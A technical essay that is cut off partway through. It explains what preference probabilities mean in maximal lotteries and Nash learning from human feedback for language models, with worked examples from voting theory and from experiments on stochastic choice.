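# What a preference probability means: shares of annotators, one person's random choices and model estimates in maximal lotteries

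## Preference probabilities and maximal lotteries

A preference probability, P(a over b), is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how often, or how widely, people prefer option a to option b. P(a over b) and P(b over a) add up to 1. Language model developers collect many of these preferences by having annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Some training methods start from a table of preference probabilities and steer the model toward a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the options that a rule from voting theory derives from the table. The rule works on any such table, but the meaning of its output depends on where the probabilities came from.

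P(a over b) = 0.6 can be read in three ways. On the share reading, the number is a fraction of a population. For example, 60 people out of 100 prefer a, the other 40 prefer b, and all of them would answer the same way next week. On the individual-choice reading, a single person picks a on 6 occasions out of 10. On the model-estimate reading, 0.6 is a prediction rather than a direct count. It comes from a preference model, a neural network that learns from the pooled labels of many annotators to predict which of two responses people will favour, and quite possibly nobody has ever compared this pair.

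Win and loss counts don't show whether a preference probability is a share of annotators or reflects one person's random choices. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models by counting, for each pair, how many comparisons one model won and lost against the other. Sixty wins and forty losses give the same entry whether a hundred people voted once each or one person voted a hundred times. A pair with no comparisons gets the same entry as an exact tie.

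### Margins, Condorcet winners and cycles

The arithmetic is easier with margins than with probabilities. The margin of a over b is

M(a,b) = P(a over b) − P(b over a) = 2P(a over b) − 1,

so a probability of 0.6 is a margin of 0.2. Margins run from −1 to 1, with 0 for a tie, and M(b,a) is always −M(a,b). The table of all margins is the margin matrix. An option a "beats" b when M(a,b) is positive, however small it is.

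A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) gives an example with 900 voters and options 1, 2 and 3. Three hundred voters rank them 1, 2, 3, another 300 rank them 1, 3, 2, and the other 300 rank them 2, 3, 1. Two thirds of the voters prefer option 1 to each of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner, even though a third of the voters rank it last.

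Some tables have no such winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people and three colours. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though no individual's preferences do.

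### The game behind the lottery

When no single option wins, a maximal lottery can still select one by chance. It is a probability distribution over the options whose expected margin against every other distribution is at least zero. The expected margin of one distribution against another is the average margin between an option drawn from the first and an option drawn from the second. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, states the same condition in probabilities: a draw from the lottery beats a draw from any other distribution at least half the time. Checking the lottery against each single option is enough, because its margin against a mixture is an average of its margins against the mixture's members.

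Game theory shows that such a distribution always exists. In the relevant game, two players each name an option, possibly at random, without seeing the other's choice. If the first names a and the second names b, the first gains M(a,b) and the second loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that this game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has a strategy that keeps the first player's average gain to at most v. The game is the same for both players, so swapping them turns v into −v without changing the game, and v must be 0. The first player's strategy therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against every opponent, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. The second player can use the same strategy, and when both do,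 they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by switching.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that option. With only two options, P(a over b) = 0.6 therefore means that the lottery picks a with probability 1, not 0.6. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) contrasts this with random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of a randomly chosen voter and so picks a with probability 0.6. A maximal lottery on two options switches from one to the other at exactly 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 give the same result. An error in the preference probability changes that result only if it moves the number across 0.5.

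In a cycle the sizes of the margins matter too.

### Three options in a cycle

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and write p(a), p(b) and p(c) for the weights of the lottery. The lottery must not lose on average to any single option, which gives three conditions:

- against a: p(c)·M(c,a) − p(b)·M(a,b) ≥ 0
- against b: p(a)·M(a,b) − p(c)·M(b,c) ≥ 0
- against c: p(b)·M(b,c) − p(a)·M(c,a) ≥ 0

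Now multiply the condition against a by M(b,c), the condition against b by M(c,a) and the condition against c by M(a,b), and add them up. Every term cancels, so the total is zero. The multipliers are all positive and none of the left-hand sides is negative, which means that each left-hand side must itself be zero. Solving the three equations gives

p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = M(b,c) : M(c,a) : M(a,b).

Each option's weight is proportional to the margin of the one contest it does not take part in. If a's margin over b grows, an opponent who always names a does better whenever the lottery picks b. The only way to offset this is to put more weight on c, the option that beats a.

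Here is a case with numbers. Let M(a,b) = 0.6, M(b,c) = 0.6 and M(c,a) = 0.4. The margin matrix, with each row's margin over each column, is:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| b | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

The weights are in the ratio 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.6. Dividing by their sum, 1.6, gives 0.375 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.375 for c. Against an opponent who always names a, the lottery gains 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15 from c and loses 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 from b, so the net result is zero. It is also zero against an opponent who always names b or always names c.

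Longer cycles behave similarly. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that a cycle of any length, in which each option beats the next and ties with all options not adjacent to it, has an equilibrium with positive weight on every option. With more than three options, that equilibrium need not be the only one.

### What scaling does and does not change

Multiplying every margin by the same positive number does not change the maximal lottery, because the definition requires only that expected margins be at least zero, and a positive multiplier does not change their signs. For example, halving all the margins moves every probability halfway toward 0.5. The example's probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.65, 0.65 and 0.6, but the weights are still 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375.

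The halved table, unlike the original, could also come from counting people who each rank the three options. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 rank them a, b, c, 25 rank them b, c, a, 25 rank them c, a, b and 10 rank them c, b, a. Then 65 prefer a to b, 65 prefer b to c and 60 prefer c to a. Anyone who ranks the options agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the three shares can add up to at most 2. In the original table they add up to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3. To reach that total, at least 30 people in 100 would each have to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A preference model's estimates can exceed the limit of 2 unless its designers build it in.

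Brandt's (2022) lecture slides, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, which have the same title as the paper, contain a similar pair of tables. One comes from twelve voters and has margins of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 around the cycle. The other has twice those margins, and both give the weights 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Brandt remarks that the entries could be probabilities of dominance, relative strengths or fractions of voters, and the choice makes no difference to computing the lottery.

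Scaling the margins leaves the lottery unchanged only when they are all scaled by the same factor. If M(a,b) alone falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the other two margins in the worked example keep their values, the weights become roughly 0.46 for a, 0.31 for b and 0.23 for c. Option c loses more than a third of its probability, although only the margin between a and b has changed. Anything that shrinks some margins more than others will therefore change the lottery, even if the same option still wins each pair.

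### From voting theory to language models

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently developed it in more detail in 1984. As Brandl and colleagues recount, Kreweras kept only the sign of each margin, which gives any three-option cycle equal weights, while Fishburn's more general treatment also covered the version in which sizes count. The same paper showed that two consistency axioms single out that version. Researchers in several fields have since rediscovered the rule under other names. In machine learning it arrived through dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions, observes which one wins a duel partly decided by chance, and tries to find the best action. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, wanted a goal for the learner that would exist even without a Condorcet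 winner, and called their solution the "von Neumann winner". It is a maximal lottery. (Their P(a,b) is the margin, from −1 to 1, so their numbers need converting before anyone compares them with probabilities.)

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language-model training and introduced a method of the same name, NLHF. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives each response a single score and trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. Single scores cannot represent a cycle, since a would have to score above b, b above c and c above a. NLHF instead uses a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses, a and b, and outputs P(a over b). The language model then plays the game described above, with responses as the options. It generates one response, an opponent built from its current and earlier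 versions generates another, and the preference model's output is the reward. Training aims at the equilibrium, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses P itself as the payoff of this game instead of the margin. The optimal strategies stay the same, because P is half the margin plus a constant. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that NLHF and several of its variants approximate maximal lotteries. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the match is exact when the prompt is fixed, the set of candidate responses is finite and there is no regularization.

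Deployed versions of NLHF include regularization, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model before this stage of training. With regularization, the equilibrium is no longer invariant to scaling the margins, because the penalty does not shrink with them. Halving every margin has the same effect on the equilibrium as doubling the penalty. Scaling the table's entries toward 0.5 therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, even though the pure maximal lottery stays the same.

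Munos and colleagues illustrate the method with three types of people and three responses. Type 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 always prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 always prefers 3 to 2. For every other pair, each type is equally likely to prefer either response. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, response 2 beats 1 by a margin of 0.30, while 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2 by 0.35 each. The weight formula gives 0.35 to response 1, 0.35 to response 2 and 0.30 to response 3. A reward model that gives each response a single score would put all the probability on response 1.

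The example mixes two of the readings in one table. P(response 2 over response 1) is 0.65, of which 30 points come from people who firmly prefer response 2 and 35 from everyone else, who choose between the two with even odds. The paper suggests reading P as the probability that "a randomly chosen human prefers" one response to the other. This doesn't specify whether the randomness comes from the choice of person, the answer that person happens to give, or both. Brandl and Brandt also describe a use of the mathematics without voters. Agents meet in random pairs and try to convert each other to their opinions, with a given probability that one opinion beats another. In a large population, the mix of opinions stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time.

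The formula for the lottery is settled, but three questions about it depend on what the probabilities represent. The first is whether weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 reflect a divided public, one person's wavering, or a network's fit to its training labels. The second is whether the guarantees that voting theorists proved for voters with preferences still hold, since the table may contain something else. The third is how to interpret an entry of 0.52, which could come from a population that is almost evenly split or from people who mostly agree but often mark the wrong response.

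## The probability as a share of people

If a preference probability is the share of people who prefer one option to another, a table of these probabilities is a set of election results. Each margin is one option's lead in votes divided by the number of voters, and the maximal lottery is a voting rule. Randomness comes only from which person is chosen. Halpern and colleagues define P(a over b) this way, as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a to b.

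The best argument for the share reading is that much of the disagreement between annotators is real. Training with a single reward score treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy observations of one truth. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this has worked on tasks where people largely agree. But suppose that 60 people in 100 want gentle answers to medical questions and 40 want blunt ones. Collecting more labels won't show which kind of answer is correct, because both groups have already said what they want. Someone still has to decide how to combine their preferences, which is the kind of problem voting theory studies. Its theorems take vote counts as input, and on the share reading the table contains vote counts. Maximal lotteries also suit this data because they don't depend on how strongly anyone feels, and a label records only which response won.

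### Profiles and axioms

In Brandl and colleagues' model, each voter ranks all the options, with no ties or cycles. A profile R lists the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, and R(a,b), the share who prefer a to b, is the sum of the fractions for all rankings that put a above b. In the earlier example with 100 people, 40 rank the options a, b, c and 25 rank them c, a, b, so R(a,b) = 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. A profile doesn't record who the voters are or how many there are, so any rule that uses only the profile treats all voters alike and gives the same result if every voter is copied a thousand times.

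A table of pairs holds less information than a profile. If half the voters rank the options a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every entry is 0.5. A population spread evenly over all six rankings produces the same table. Maximal lotteries depend only on the pairs, so they are the same for both populations, and a developer who has only pairwise labels can compute them.

A probabilistic social choice function, f, takes a profile and returns a set of lotteries, which nearly always contains only one. Brandl and colleagues impose two axioms on f, in addition to mild background conditions such as continuity.

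Population consistency concerns merging two groups of voters. If both groups accept a lottery, the merged group must accept it too:

f(R′) ∩ f(R″) ⊆ f(λR′ + (1 − λ)R″),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the first group's share of the merged electorate. Maximal lotteries satisfy the axiom because margins average. The merged margin matrix is λM′ + (1 − λ)M″, so a lottery whose expected margin is at least zero against every opponent in both groups also has one of at least zero in the merged group. A developer who collects labels in two countries and gets the same lottery from each can pool the data without changing the result.

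Composition consistency concerns variants of one option. Suppose every voter ranks the options in a set B next to each other, with nothing from outside B in between. Let A′ be the list of options that keeps only one member of B, called b. Then

f(R) = f(R|A′) × f(R|B),

where R|A′ is the profile restricted to A′. The product sign means that options outside B keep the probabilities they have in A′, while the members of B divide b's probability in the proportions they would get if the voters chose among them alone. Take the cycle with weights 0.375 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.375 for c, and add b′, a paraphrase of b that everyone ranks directly above or below b. If 60 percent prefer b to b′, a maximal lottery between those two picks b for certain, so b keeps its 0.25, b′ gets nothing, and a and c stay at 0.375.

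This matters for language models because they can produce any number of paraphrases of one answer, and a developer would not want the trained model to favour an answer just because the sample contained many versions of it. But the axiom gives less protection than it might seem to, because a single annotator who puts c between b and b′ is enough to break the condition. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, no matter how close the copy is.

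Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic social choice function that satisfies both axioms. Rules that return sets of winners rather than lotteries cannot satisfy both. Random dictatorship satisfies population consistency but not composition consistency. For example, if half the voters rank the options b, b′, a and the other half a, b′, b, the voters split evenly between b and b′, so composition consistency requires b′ to get half of the pair's probability. Random dictatorship gives b′ nothing because no one ranks it first. Cubing every margin before computing the lottery produces a rule that satisfies composition consistency but not population consistency, because the cube of an average is not the average of the cubes.

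The original theorem is about fractions of an electorate, while a real pool of annotators has a finite number of people. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters but still requires infinitely many potential options. If the number of potential options is finite and at least five, some other rules also satisfy both axioms, and for certain profiles they accept lotteries that are not maximal. Language models have finitely many options if, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume, the options are all responses up to some maximum length. This weakens the result only slightly, because maximal lotteries still satisfy both axioms, and Brandl and Brandt report that any other rule that does so can accept only lotteries that are at least approximately maximal.

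The theorem assumes little about how rational each voter is. Brandl and colleagues remark that maximal lotteries keep both properties even when voters have ties, gaps or cycles in their preferences. But each voter still has one fixed set of preferences, which appears once in the profile.

### Arrow's conditions

A second characterization starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow wanted a method that turns individual preferences into a collective ranking and meets two conditions. Pareto optimality requires the collective ranking to respect unanimous preferences. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective preference among some options to depend only on individuals' preferences among those options. With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets both conditions. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, avoid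 this result by comparing lotteries instead of single options and allowing collective preferences to be cyclic.

They first show what individuals must be like for this to work. Suppose there are at least four options, the method treats everyone equally, and people may hold a wide enough variety of preferences. Then each person must compare lotteries by a single rule, preferring lottery p to lottery q when a draw from p is more likely to be the better of the two in that person's eyes. In symbols, a person has φ(a,b) = 1 for preferring a to b, −1 for preferring b to a and 0 for indifference, and prefers p to q when

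Σ p(a)·q(b)·φ(a,b) > 0,

with the sum running over all pairs of options. With at least five options, the only collective preference that meets Arrow's conditions and treats everyone equally comes from adding up everyone's φ. The total for a and b is the number of people who prefer a minus the number who prefer b, so the sum is the margin matrix in votes, and the collectively best lotteries are the maximal ones.

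Brandl and Brandt also describe the collective comparison using a random draw of one option from p, one from q and one person from the population. The group prefers p to q if the person is more likely to prefer the option from p than the one from q. The probability that the person prefers the option from p is the share reading's P, averaged over the two lotteries.

The assumption about individuals is much stronger here than in the theorem about consistency. It ignores strength of feeling, so someone who ranks A first, then B, C and D must prefer a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C to getting B for certain, however awful C is. It can also make a person's preferences between lotteries cyclic even when their ranking of the options is consistent. For the same person, C for certain beats a lottery with a 2/5 chance of A and a 3/5 chance of D. That lottery narrowly beats one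 with a 3/5 chance of B and a 2/5 chance of D, which in turn beats C. Experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, cited by Brandl and Brandt, provide some evidence that people do compare lotteries this way. Ordinary preference data can't settle the question, because annotators compare responses, not lotteries.

Brandl and Brandt illustrate the rule with 100 delegates who must divide a national budget and have four proposals before them. Of these delegates, 25 rank the proposals A, B, C, D; 20 rank them B, A, C, D; 45 rank them C, A, D, B; and 10 rank them D, B, C, A. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery gives these weights, which here stand for shares of money rather than chances:

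| Proposal | Delegates who rank it first | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1/6 |
| B | 20 | 1/6 |
| C | 45 | 2/3 |
| D | 10 | 0 |

The weights in the lottery are not shares of people, although the entries in the margin matrix come from counting people. C gets a weight of two thirds because A's margin over B is four times as large as each of the other two margins in the cycle. So if a language model gives one answer a quarter of the time, that doesn't mean a quarter of the public favours it, even if every entry in the model's preference table is an exact headcount.

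### From voters to annotators

Maura-Rivero and colleagues apply this theory to language models. In their main theorem, P(a over b) is the probability that an individual drawn uniformly from society prefers a. The theorem concerns the distribution over responses that does best in the worst case when its payoff is P(a over b) plus half the probability of indifference. This distribution is the maximal lottery for that society. (A corollary covers annotators who choose at random when they are indifferent.)

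To prove this, let N(a,b) be the number of people, out of n, who prefer a to b. Because each person is equally likely to be drawn, P(a over b) = N(a,b)/n. Dividing every margin by n doesn't change the lottery, and neither does the constant that separates probabilities from margins, so the game with probabilities as payoffs has the same solution as the game with vote counts. Reading the probability as a share of people relies on the equation P(a over b) = N(a,b)/n, which holds only if each person gives one definite answer.

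Their experiments use a simulated population and a single prompt, which asks for a favourite colour out of red, blue and green. Each dataset has 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, the program draws two colours at random and a person from the population, then records which colour that person ranks higher. The researchers then train two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They train one with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model, and the other with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method related to NLHF in which the model's answers compete against each other. The second copy's reward is the percentage of voters in the dataset who prefer one colour to the other, so its training uses no learned preference model.

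In the first population, two people in five rank red first, then green, then blue, and three in five rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by 60 to 40, but the copy with the reward model still answers red almost every time. Its scores follow the total number of pairwise wins, and red has seven (two from each of the first two people and one from each of the other three), against six for blue and two for green. The self-play copy answers blue almost every time. When the researchers remove green from the options, the copy with the reward model switches to blue, and the self-play copy continues to answer blue. In the last population, the preferences of three equal groups form a cycle. The self-play copy gives each colour about a third of the time, and the other copy settles on one colour, which happened to be green.

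Each simulated person has a fixed ranking and always answers according to it. The only randomness in the data comes from which people and pairs the program draws, and this has little effect at this sample size. With about 680 comparisons per pair, an observed share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so sampling is very unlikely to reverse the majority. The experiment is good evidence that self-play training can find the maximal lottery when the table holds true shares. It does not test how the method performs when people sometimes mark the response they like less.

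### When the lottery mixes

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, also treat P as the expected fraction of individuals who prefer one response to another, and assume that every individual has a strict ranking. They show that, if there are no exact ties, a model trained with NLHF without regularization randomizes among responses to a prompt if and only if there is no Condorcet winner.

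If no two responses tie, a maximal lottery that puts all its probability on one response must put it on a Condorcet winner, because that response cannot lose to any other. A maximal lottery cannot mix exactly two responses, because one of them beats the other. An opponent who always gives the stronger response would tie when the lottery draws that response and win when it draws the weaker one. A maximal lottery that mixes responses therefore includes at least three.

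Liu and colleagues then calculate the probability that a Condorcet winner exists if each annotator's ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely. This assumption is known as impartial culture. With m annotators and n responses, the probability falls roughly in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three annotators that is 1/√n, and for any even number it is 1/n. With enough responses a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without regularization.

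Impartial culture makes people's rankings as unlike each other as possible, and Brandl and colleagues call it highly unrealistic. They cite a review of 37 empirical studies that concluded majority cycles are probably not widespread. In simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a common spatial model of politics, a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three options and 59 percent of the time with 50. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that cycles are rare, arguing that opinions on subjective prompts can be very diverse, and a language model has far more than 50 possible responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also think it unlikely that one text would beat all others. They suggest aiming for the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members each beat everything outside it. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, this might be a collection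 of good summaries.

Even when the lottery mixes several options, "preserving minority preferences" overstates what it does. The ten delegates who put D first get nothing from the budget, although the lottery mixes three other proposals. When there is a Condorcet winner, as in the first colour experiment, a minority of 40 percent gets nothing. If the probabilities are read as shares of people, the lottery is a form of majority rule, and anyone who wants outputs in proportion to support needs a different rule.

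### Which tables a population can produce

Consistent rankers can produce a cycle, but only a fairly weak one. Around any three options,

1 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

The table with a total of 2.3 exceeds the upper limit. The lower limit holds because a ranker who rejected all three preferences would have a cycle in the other direction, so each ranker must agree with at least one. It is impossible for everyone to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, since the shares would add up to 3. At least one link in any three-option cycle must have a share of 2/3 or less. In the last population of the colour experiment, all three links have a share of exactly 2/3. In a cycle of k options, each ranker agrees with at most k − 1 of the k links, so the smallest share can't exceed (k − 1)/k.

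Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) report in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* that the converse holds for tables with up to five options, so if every triple satisfies the inequality, some population of consistent rankers could have produced the table. Tables with more options must meet further conditions. The tables that consistent rankers can produce form a geometric body called the linear order polytope. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) expresses doubt that anyone could find a manageable list of conditions for every number of options, because a closely related problem is NP-hard.

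Failing the test rules out a single population of consistent rankers, but passing it does not show that the shares came from one. Munos and colleagues' three types of people, who often choose with even odds, produce shares of 0.65, 0.675 and 0.675 around their cycle. These add up to exactly 2, so the table passes. A population with no random choices would produce the same numbers if 35 percent ranked the responses 1, 3, 2, 32.5 percent ranked them 3, 2, 1 and 32.5 percent ranked them 2, 1, 3. The same inequality applies to a single decision-maker whose ranking changes from moment to moment. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) uses it to test the choices of individual language models between gambles.

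The lottery alone can't show whether the margins could have come from people with consistent rankings. Any table of margins that are whole numbers or fractions can come from such people once it is scaled down far enough. Two people who both rank a directly above b can put a ahead of b without affecting any other pair. One ranks all the other options below these two, and the other ranks them above in reverse order, so their votes on every other pair cancel. Repeating this for each pair builds up the whole table. Since scaling leaves the maximal lottery unchanged, a table that breaks the inequality has the same lottery as some table that a real electorate could produce.

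### What the reading asks of the data

An entry can be a share of people only if the population is defined and each person's preference stays the same from one occasion to the next, so that asking once is enough. Maura-Rivero and colleagues draw individuals uniformly from society and warn that the datasets need a representative sample. Real datasets can easily depart from this. If one annotator labels a thousand pairs and another labels ten, pooling the labels gives the first a hundred times as many votes.

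The shares for every pair must also come from the same population. Suppose a company sends the comparison of a with b to annotators who all rank the options a, b, c, the comparison of b with c to annotators who all rank them b, c, a, and the comparison of c with a to annotators who all rank them c, a, b. Every annotator is consistent and every label is correct, but in the resulting table a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 1. Not everyone has to label every pair, since assigning annotators to pairs at random gives the right shares on average. The colour experiment does this by drawing a new person for each comparison. Halpern and colleagues write that in practice a small group of evaluators provides sparse comparisons, and a model has to generalize from them to a much wider population of users.

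Of these conditions, stable preferences are the hardest to assume. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe two questions as a central challenge for their framework: what it means for an individual to prefer a to b, and whether showing people pairs of texts is a realistic way to find out. They leave both open. They also note that a response that suits a comedy show may be quite wrong in a professional setting, so the same person could prefer a in one context and b in another. A headcount requires one answer from that person, and the theory has no rule for choosing which to count.

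## The probability as one person's random choice

A headcount needs one answer from each person, but people who see the same question twice often answer it differently. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) therefore defined preference through probability, so that a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time. On this definition, a table of preference probabilities describes one person's choices alone.

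One reason to read the probability as one person's random choice is that every label records one person's choice on one occasion. If the same person would have answered differently an hour later, this reading treats the difference as part of what there is to measure, while a theory that gives each person one definite answer has to treat it as a defect in the data. The reading also suits the common aim of building an assistant to please its one user. The developer needs to know what that user tends to choose and how reliably, but doesn't have to decide which population to sample or how many votes a prolific annotator gets.

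### Scores with noise

Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option makes a momentary impression on the chooser, which varies around a fixed average, and that the chooser takes the option with the stronger impression. In the simplest version, the impressions are independent and normally distributed with the same spread σ. If s(a) and s(b) are the averages, then

P(a over b) = Φ((s(a) − s(b)) / (σ√2)),

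where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Duncan Luce's model of 1959 gives each option a positive weight w and sets P(a over b) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)). Writing each weight as e^s turns this into

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))),

a logistic function of the difference in scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Tversky treats both models as cases of one formula, in which P depends only on the difference between two scores and rises with it. They also belong to a wider family called random utility models, in which the value of each option fluctuates and the person always takes whichever is highest at that moment.

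If one person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, the maximal lottery gives that person their best option every time. When s(a) is greater than s(b), the term e^−(s(a) − s(b)) is less than 1, the denominator is less than 2, and P(a over b) is greater than 0.5. When the scores are equal, P is exactly 0.5, and when s(a) is lower, P is below 0.5. So the option with the highest score is a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always picks it, because a lottery with any weight elsewhere would lose to it on average. (If several options share the highest score, any mixture of them is maximal.)

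For example, suppose a person's scores are 1 for a, 0.8 for b and 0 for c. This person picks a over b only 55 percent of the time, but the lottery picks a every time. Dividing all the scores by ten would bring every choice close to a coin flip without changing the lottery. The proof also works for Thurstone's model, because it uses only the fact that a higher score means a probability above one half. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note that the same holds in language-model training. When some reward function explains the preferences, the maximal lottery (which they call the minimax winner) coincides with the best policy for that reward.

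If a single person's table yields a mixed lottery, no set of scores can explain the table. Whether the mixture is useful to that person depends on why their answers vary.

### Why one person's answers vary

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, sort the explanations for why one person's choices vary into three groups: people make errors, their preferences change, or they vary their answers on purpose.

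In a theory of error, the person has a fixed ranking and sometimes fails to choose according to it. The drift diffusion model describes how this could happen. The chooser collects evidence moment by moment, and at each step the running total changes by

α·(s(a) − s(b)) + noise,

where α is a positive constant. The person picks a when the total reaches an upper threshold and b when it reaches a lower one. If the two scores are close, the noise often carries the total to the wrong threshold. As long as errors remain less likely than correct choices, P(a over b) is above 0.5 exactly when the person prefers a, and the maximal lottery delivers their favourite.

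A changing preference can produce quite a different table. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, which is near the alumni center on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but her choice probabilities form a cycle, for the same reason that majorities in a group can.

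The maximal lottery for the adviser gives each place a probability of one third, so it sends her to the nearest place only a third of the time. Always meeting at the library would do just as well. Someone who knew the day of the week could pick the nearest place every time. If a person's preference varies with something a developer can observe, such as whether the text is for a comedy show or a business meeting, including that information in the prompt helps more than randomizing.

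People may also randomize deliberately. Someone torn between two ways of valuing the options may prefer a coin flip to either option, because the flip does tolerably well by both standards. If such a person chooses option a with probability 0.6, that could be the mixture they want, but the maximal lottery on two options would give them option a every time.

### What happens when people know the question is coming back

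Agranov and Ortoleva designed an experiment to distinguish deliberate randomization from the other two explanations. They asked 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between two gambles in each round, and paid them for one randomly selected round. In the first part, ten questions came up several times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance.

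Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent still did when the same question came three times in a row. Nearly all the changes were on four hard questions, in which neither gamble was clearly better. On each of these, between 39 and 51 percent of students varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart, and between 33 and 48 percent when they were in a row. On the other questions, at most 6 percent varied their answers.

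A momentary slip or a shift in mood doesn't easily explain switching within seconds. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the median student took 7 seconds to answer it the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so few students can have thought it through again. In the first part, students could also pay a small fee to have the computer flip a coin, and 29 percent did so at least once. Of the students who varied their answers in a row, 79 percent later said they had done it deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify.

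Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomization was the main cause. They also note that the test assumes a preference stays the same through three consecutive repetitions, and that a model in which it shifts with every question could explain the same data. Later work is divided. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the inconsistency and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, experimentally tested rival explanations for why people choose mixtures and attributes most of the mixtures to stochastic choice. Only a small proportion fitted a real taste for mixing or an inability to compare the options.

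People also change their answers when the choice involves no gamble. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 57 other students whether they and two other people should get $13 each, or whether they should get $17, one of the others $27 and the other $1. The students answered this question three times in a row, and 42 percent of them changed their answer. Annotators probably have less reason to hedge than these students, because no single label determines their pay. But choosing between a kind answer and a frank one is much more like the hard questions than the easy ones.

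### Cycles in one person's choices

Tversky wanted to know whether one person's choice probabilities could form a cycle, and designed five gambles to produce one. The prize fell from $5.00 for gamble a to $4.00 for gamble e, in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Someone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

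Out of 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky selected the eight who leaned this way in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions they chose between each pair 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. The first participant picked the row gamble over the column gamble with these frequencies:

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
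| b | | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| c | | | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| d | | | | 0.85 |

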